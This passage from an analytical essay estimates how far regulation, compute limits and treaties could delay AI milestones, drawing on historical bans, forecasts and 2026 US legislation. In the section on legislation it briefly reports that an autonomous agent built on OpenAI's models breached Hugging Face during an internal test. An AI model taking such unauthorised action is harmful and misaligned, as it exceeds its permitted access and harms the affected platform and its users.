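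Erdil and Besiroglu also cite an older case. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machines, to keep the technologies of the Industrial Revolution at home. People smuggled out machines and blueprints, workers left anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England failed to slow the spread of these technologies meaningfully, but they don't estimate how many years of delay the bans caused. Like chip export controls, the bans were meant to stop others from catching up, not to slow the leader.

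There are good reasons to doubt that arms control is the right model. The review grants that the largest training runs need so much hardware that governments could enforce limits on them for some time. Nuclear weapons had an obvious military use from the start, while the value of more advanced AI to a government depends on whether the government can control it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argues that if people expected a kind of AI to destroy its makers, they would have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine. On that view, governments' incentives depend on their beliefs about the danger, which can change.

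The same history can also support opposite conclusions. Grace cites nuclear non-proliferation as an example of impressive coordination, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite arms control as an example of the limits of coordination. Both descriptions are fair, because an agreement can keep most countries from building a weapon and still fail to stop a few. Those few exceptions are enough to undo most of the delay in a forecast of when the first developer reaches a milestone, but the agreement would still count as a large success in a forecast of how many countries will have the technology.

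The review's question also differs from the one a policy multiplier answers. The review considers regulation unlikely to block explosive growth, which would mean holding AI back for several decades, but accepts that regulation may delay the economic impact. Someone who expects a treaty to delay a milestone by five years can therefore agree with nearly everything in this part of the review.

### Why famous halts are a biased sample

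Grace lists valuable technologies that she believes people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for roughly three decades, from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban amounts to a rate factor of zero for one stage of development in one country.

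The list refutes the claim that no valuable technology can be slowed. But Grace chose these technologies because they had slowed down, so we can't use them to estimate how often attempts to restrict a technology succeed. Suppose governments restrict 100 technologies, delaying 10 of them by 20 years each and the other 90 by six months each. The average delay is about 2.5 years and the median is six months. Someone who collects only the famous halts will find just the 10 long delays and report an average of 20 years.

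Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by choosing technologies for their large economic effects, which favours those that escaped control. The machines of the Industrial Revolution are famous because they spread and changed the world. If a restriction had kept an equally promising machine from spreading, few people would know its name. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that there is little historical evidence, since few technologies have ever had the potential to raise output tenfold.

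It is also hard to tell how much of a delay the restriction caused. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace uses this to argue that economic forces are weaker than people assume, since no regulator stood in the way. The example also shows that a slow technology isn't always evidence that a policy worked. If penicillin had been under a moratorium during those 11 years, the moratorium would now look very effective, even though the delay would have happened without it. Nuclear power raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Turning its history into a policy factor would require separating the effect of regulation from the effects of borrowing costs, electricity demand and the price of other fuels, and Grace doesn't try to do this.

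Even the careful studies have a selection problem. Researchers can measure a restriction's effect well when a similar group is not restricted and the activity produces something they can count. The studies therefore tend to cover partial, national rules in fields with good records, such as the American stem cell policy. A strict worldwide halt would leave no comparison group, and work that moved into secret laboratories would produce no papers to count. The measured factors of 0.4 to 0.7 may be a poor guide to the effect of an enforced treaty, which could be larger or smaller.

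Researchers would get a less biased sample if they listed every moratorium, ban or funding limit that governments adopted in a given period, without first checking how each turned out. They would then follow all of them, including those that officials quietly dropped after a year. The share that still had an effect after ten years would be a much better starting point for a policy multiplier than a list of memorable examples.

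## What evidence would justify assuming a very large policy effect?

Some supporters of a slowdown expect delays far longer than any that researchers have measured. One commenter on Plan A suggested that governments heavily restrict the supply of compute instead of concentrating on algorithms. Algorithms would keep improving, but much more slowly for lack of compute. The commenter thought that in many possible worlds this restriction alone would cause a delay of 15 to 30 years.

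In the running example, a policy that starts in year 2 delays the milestone by 15 years only if r is 2/17, or about 0.12. A 30-year delay requires an r of 2/32, or about 0.06. Each value depends on several claims about politics and technology that need separate support.

### The parts of the claim

A policy can have a very large effect only if several conditions all hold. Governments have to adopt it, and it has to cover every developer who could reach the milestone. It has to cut compute deeply, and that cut has to slow progress a lot. Developers have to comply, and the policy has to last. Whatever accumulates while the policy is in force must not undo the delay after it ends.

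| Part | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A binding law or treaty in force | Polls, bills, voluntary pledges | Repeated failures to pass milder laws |
| Coverage | A list of all capable developers, all of them bound | Rules for the leading companies of one country | A close rival outside the rules |
| Depth of the cut | Metered research compute far below its old level | A headline percentage of planned capacity | Companies shift chips from customers to research |
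| Effect on progress | Similar research teams make far fewer advances with less compute | Polls of researchers, models fitted to past trends | Teams with little compute keep pace without copying |
| Compliance | Inspectors reliably find violations staged to test them | Heavy penalties on paper | Smuggling, or cases that officials let drop |
| Duration | Similar limits that outlasted several governments | An end date in the text | Exemptions within a few years |
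| What follows | Counts showing that stocks of chips and unused ideas stayed small | An assumption that progress resumes at its old speed | A growing stock of idle chips |

Suppose the policy has a 20% chance of adoption, and each of the other six parts has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that everything holds is 0.2 × 0.8⁶, or about 5%. Multiplying this way can easily make a claim look less likely than it is. A government alarmed enough to adopt a drastic policy will probably enforce it, so the later probabilities may be well above 80%. A part can also fail only partially. If compliance is half as good as planned, the delay may shrink from 15 years to 5 rather than to zero.

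US controls on chip exports to China provide some evidence against assuming that companies would comply with a strict policy and that it would last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department, and Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its export blacklist until November 2026. The rules had also loosened by then. In December 2025, about three years after the controls began, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a fairly advanced chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though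 none had shipped. A forecaster who assumes twelve or more years of constant strictness would need to explain why a limit on domestic AI companies would hold up better.

### A ten-year break-even test

In the earlier break-even table, a ten-year delay from a policy that starts in year 2 required an r of 2/12, or 0.17, which is a slowdown factor of 6 kept up for twelve years. The forum analysis of a tenfold cut in research compute also gives about 6, but that figure measures something different, so it doesn't show that such a cut would delay the milestone by ten years.

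The forum analysis's factor of 6 applies after the Automated Coder. For a cut two years earlier, which is closer to the running example, its median is about 5. That factor would stretch the two remaining years to ten, a delay of 8 years. The interval for the later period runs from 3.5 to 8, which would give delays of 5 to 14 years.

The baselines also differ, but this difference makes the estimated delay longer. The sixfold estimate is for a cut on top of a freeze in compute, and in the simulations described earlier, the freeze alone made the remaining wait 1.8 to 4 times as long. If the factor of 5 comes on top of that, the two-year wait becomes 18 to 40 years, a delay of 16 to 38 years.

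The commenter's 15 to 30 years is therefore not absurd, because a published model can produce it, but only if research compute falls tenfold everywhere and then stays flat for decades. Both factors also come from the same family of models, so an error shared by those models would affect both.

The table shows what else would have to hold in the running example.

| Requirement | 10-year delay | 15-year delay | 30-year delay |
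|---|---|---|---|
| Time the policy must last | 12 years | 17 years | 32 years |
| Speed of all progress, compared with normal | 17% | 12% | 6% |
| Speed of software progress if hardware growth stops completely | 42% | 29% | 16% |
| Speed of an uncovered rival, compared with its normal speed | 31% | 22% | 12% |
| Chance that an agreement lasts long enough | 44% | 31% | 11% |

The rival from the earlier example starts 0.6 orders of magnitude behind and gains 0.8 a year. By year 2 it has 3.0 orders of magnitude left, so it can gain at most 0.25 a year if it is to arrive in year 14 or later. It might slow down by itself if most of its progress comes from copying, but otherwise the policy has to apply to it too. The last row assumes the 50% chance of collapse within ten years that one of Plan A's authors gave, spread evenly over time.

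Whether a policy could meet the software requirement depends on how the dispute over compute is resolved. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, software progress dies out once compute stops growing, so even the requirement in the 30-year column could be met. The forecaster who simulated a freeze expected software to average about half its normal speed over the first 12 years. That is too fast for a ten-year delay, so the policy would also have to take away compute that companies already have.

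A participant in a forum debate on export controls guessed that with five times less compute, algorithmic progress would be about half as fast while humans do the research and 3.5 times slower once AI does all of it. At the same elasticities, a tenfold cut would reduce algorithmic progress to 37% of its normal speed with human researchers and 17% with AI researchers. A tenfold cut therefore just passes the ten-year test but fails the 15-year test while humans do the research. Once AI does the research, it passes the 15-year test and narrowly fails the 30-year test. These are one person's guesses, and a modest change in either would alter the result. Better measurement of how algorithmic progress depends on compute would do more to settle the 15-to-30-year claim than further work on the scenario.

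Some commenters proposed destroying a large share of existing chips, the factories and the lithography machines, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them, so that nobody could restart at once if the agreement collapsed. The relevant evidence would be how long the industry takes to rebuild. SMEE has had almost no share of the lithography market in 23 years, which suggests that rebuilding could take a long time, although engineers who have already built such machines would presumably be faster. A defender of Plan A replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of data centres but could be decisive in one without them.

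### Is anyone likely to adopt such a policy?

The chance that governments adopt a policy needs its own evidence. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held a two-day workshop on this question. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median answers. Around 20 forecasters and subject experts took part, but only 5 or 6 answered a typical question, and Aldred advises against treating the results as authoritative.

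They saw little chance of meaningful American action before 2027. They gave a 15% chance to limits on compute capacity by 2027, 15% to mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and 7% to compulsory usage-tracking firmware on chips by 2028. They gave a 16% chance to a US-China treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030, and a 50% chance to three of the largest AI companies jointly committing to constrain development or deployment before 2027.

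By the end of November 2026, Congress had not limited anyone's compute, so the participants' pessimism about caps looks justified. They seem to have been too pessimistic about reporting. Within six months of the workshop, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report very large training runs, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order is a useful example for forecasters because the government adopted it sooner than expected and dropped it after about 15 months. We can't infer much about the participants' skill from these outcomes, since an event with a 15% chance usually doesn't happen.

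The participants also put the chance of American compute restrictions by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first, and at 10% otherwise. To count as moderate, a catastrophe needed only to draw a public statement of concern from a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

An AI incident can evidently prompt a bill within days, but the bill may not quickly become law. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems after a serious incident. Four months later, it was still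 in committee.

The bill would also cover only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The breach began during an internal test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. A company could reach the Automated Coder internally without the law applying to that system.

### The position at the end of 2026

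In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development. It suggests that companies and the government accept some oversight, but it doesn't justify moving a policy multiplier away from 1.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November midterm elections, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. President Trump opposes a slowdown, so a drastic slowdown bill would need either his signature or dozens of Republican votes.

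Two pending bills are drastic enough to matter here. Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a commentary hostile to both, sets out their terms:

- The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and power bills. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.
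- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid training or modifying any AI system that took 10^25 or more operations to train. That pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Superintelligence would remain illegal permanently.

The moratorium resembles the freeze in the break-even test, but without the tenfold cut. The other bill comes close to r = 0 for the companies it covers, but it could end as soon as the new department is ready. Heffernan reports that neither version of the superintelligence ban had received a hearing or a vote. Its Senate sponsor, Bernie Sanders, plans to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

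State and local limits are more likely in the short run. Voters approved dozens of local restrictions on data centres in November. Singh, in *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*, adds that the new governor of Texas, which is expected to provide about 25–30% of planned US capacity, had promised to stop approving new data centres. But Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton that companies can move data centres to other states, to other countries or even into space.

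Under generous assumptions, these limits could produce a multiplier of about 0.65. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity, as reported in International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Suppose that the whole 45% is lost, that the same happens worldwide, and that research compute follows the stock of chips. The stock then grows 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. In orders of magnitude, that is 65% of the old rate, so the proportional rule gives r = 0.65 while the moratoria last. To reach 0.17 this way, governments would have to block almost 90% of new capacity worldwide for twelve years.

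Even that 0.65 may take years to appear. A banker quoted by NDTV (2026) expected capacity already under construction to keep model upgrades on schedule through 2028, and saw a larger risk to projects planned for later.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed a milder binding speed limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes his outline for legislation, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If a new generation normally takes six months and all work stops for the full 90 days, each generation takes nine months and r is 0.67. A 90-day wait would give r = 0.17 only if a new generation otherwise took 18 days. That might happen during a very fast takeoff, so such a rule would slow progress most when progress was fastest.

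Forecasts of a binding slowdown are scarce, and the closest ones cover weaker measures. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's prediction market *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 26% chance that the federal government would impose at least one new safety requirement on a private AI developer that year. On a related question, listed beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision* (2025), forecasters gave a 35% chance of mandatory safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029, but that forecast dates from September 2025 and so predates the events of 2026.

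A required safety test that every model passes would satisfy both questions but hardly slow anything down. These numbers are therefore rough upper limits on the chance of a federal slowdown law over those periods, rather than estimates of it. The chance could still be higher, because a moratorium that Congress justified by electricity bills might not count as a safety requirement.

Individual predictions differ on when AI legislation will pass. The journalist Shakeel Hashim expected a law on frontier models in the first months of 2027 and thought Trump might sign it, while an investor quoted by NDTV considered sweeping laws unlikely before 2029. The law firm Crowell & Moring's outlook, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill with the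 clearest bipartisan support in that outlook. The bill would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, but it would not halt their construction.

A forecaster could reasonably put the probability of some federal AI law by 2029 well above the old 35%. A law strict enough to produce r = 0.17 is much less likely, and one that also binds China is less likely still.

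### How assumed numbers travel

Evidence can look stronger than it is when several documents repeat the same guess. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to cap both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to development. The worked scenario starts from judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Using outside risk assessors reduces that chance to about 40%. There are three frontier companies, and the leading country can spare about a year. Gan states that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates".

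The paper has no measurement of how well safety research works, so it infers this from the project's guesses. It treats the assessor regime as a 12-month pause, which is Gan's own assumption, and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk. If the project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give 3.6%.

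Later results depend on the fitted value. For instance, Gan finds that no rule can fulfill both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fit implies. The algebra is useful because it shows which quantities matter, but quoting 0.57 without its origin would present a guess as a finding.

Gan set the risk cap at the level that uses up exactly one year at the fitted productivity, so the paper's year of delay is an input and can't serve as evidence that a risk cap delays AI by a year. The model also assumes that the company complies with the rule and that compute grows regardless of the rule, and it includes no rival, so it can't support a claim about compliance or coverage.

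Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* also assumes that a rival needs about a year to catch up, and the assumption has the same origin. A reader who finds it in the project's proposal and in both papers could mistake one source for three. Forethought's fivefold speed-up from ten times the compute and the forum analysis's sixfold slowdown from a tenth of it also share a source, the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement adds little evidence. Before using a number for a large policy effect, a forecaster should trace it to its first appearance and record whether someone measured it, asked experts for it or assumed it.

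### Who has to prove what?

One view holds that forecasters should stay near the measured factors unless they have very strong evidence for a more extreme one. A factor of 0.17 that holds worldwide for twelve years is far outside the historical record, in which the best-measured factors run from 0.4 to 0.7. It would also dominate any average that included it.

Others reply that r = 1 is an assumption too, and that people adopt it mostly because it requires no work. They add that the historical record consists of weak policies. Neither the GDPR nor the American stem cell rule aimed to stop a technology, so their effects are weak evidence about a policy that does. If inspectors kept large numbers of chips from running, nobody would need a historical study to conclude that large training runs had stopped.

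The second view is right about how an enforced limit affects what it directly controls, because that follows from how AI training works. A sceptic who claims that r would stay near 1 under full enforcement therefore has a heavier burden of proof than the advocate. The first view is right about nearly everything else. Historical cases are evidence about whether governments adopt strict rules, how much activity moves elsewhere and how long the rules last, and an advocate can't dismiss that evidence by assuming a better policy. Neither history nor engineering settles how much software progress is possible with little compute.

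The same standard should apply to baseline forecasts of fast AI progress. A forecast in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top experts in 18 months also has no historical precedent. Someone who accepts that forecast because a model supports it can't reject a large slowdown merely because the evidence for it is a model.

How much evidence a forecaster needs also depends on how they use the factor. Giving a ten-year delay a 5% chance requires only a reason to think the policy is possible, because it moves the mean arrival date by just half a year and hardly changes the median. Making r = 0.17 the central case requires good evidence for every part in the table.

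### Scenarios and forecasts

Many large slowdowns appear in "what if" scenarios, which serve a different purpose from forecasts. Such a scenario assumes that a policy exists and describes what would follow. Its dates, quantities and people's reactions have to be consistent with one another.

One reader of Plan A raised an objection of this kind, noting that without an agreement superintelligence would arrive about a year after the pause's start date, yet a hidden project in the scenario needs more than ten years to do that last year of work. Under the formula behind the sixfold estimate, one year of work takes ten if a project has about a nineteenth of the compute it would otherwise have used. A hidden project with a small share of the world's chips could have that little, so the scenario is consistent with the formula, at least before counting the help the project would get from published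 research. This consistency shows that the events could happen together, but not how likely they are.

The 2023 workshop produced both a story about a strict treaty and a probability for a weaker one. One of the organisers' four scenarios for 2030, "The Pause Perdures", describes a world that has chosen to stop near the level of GPT-4 or its successor. In the participants' story of how this happens, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, the scandal brings governments together, and a treaty bans training runs above 10^28 operations. China resists at first, then signs because its supply of AI chips depends on signing. The story includes a motive for each government and a way to enforce each rule. Yet the workshop's median estimate was 16% for a much weaker treaty that only made large training runs visible to both countries.
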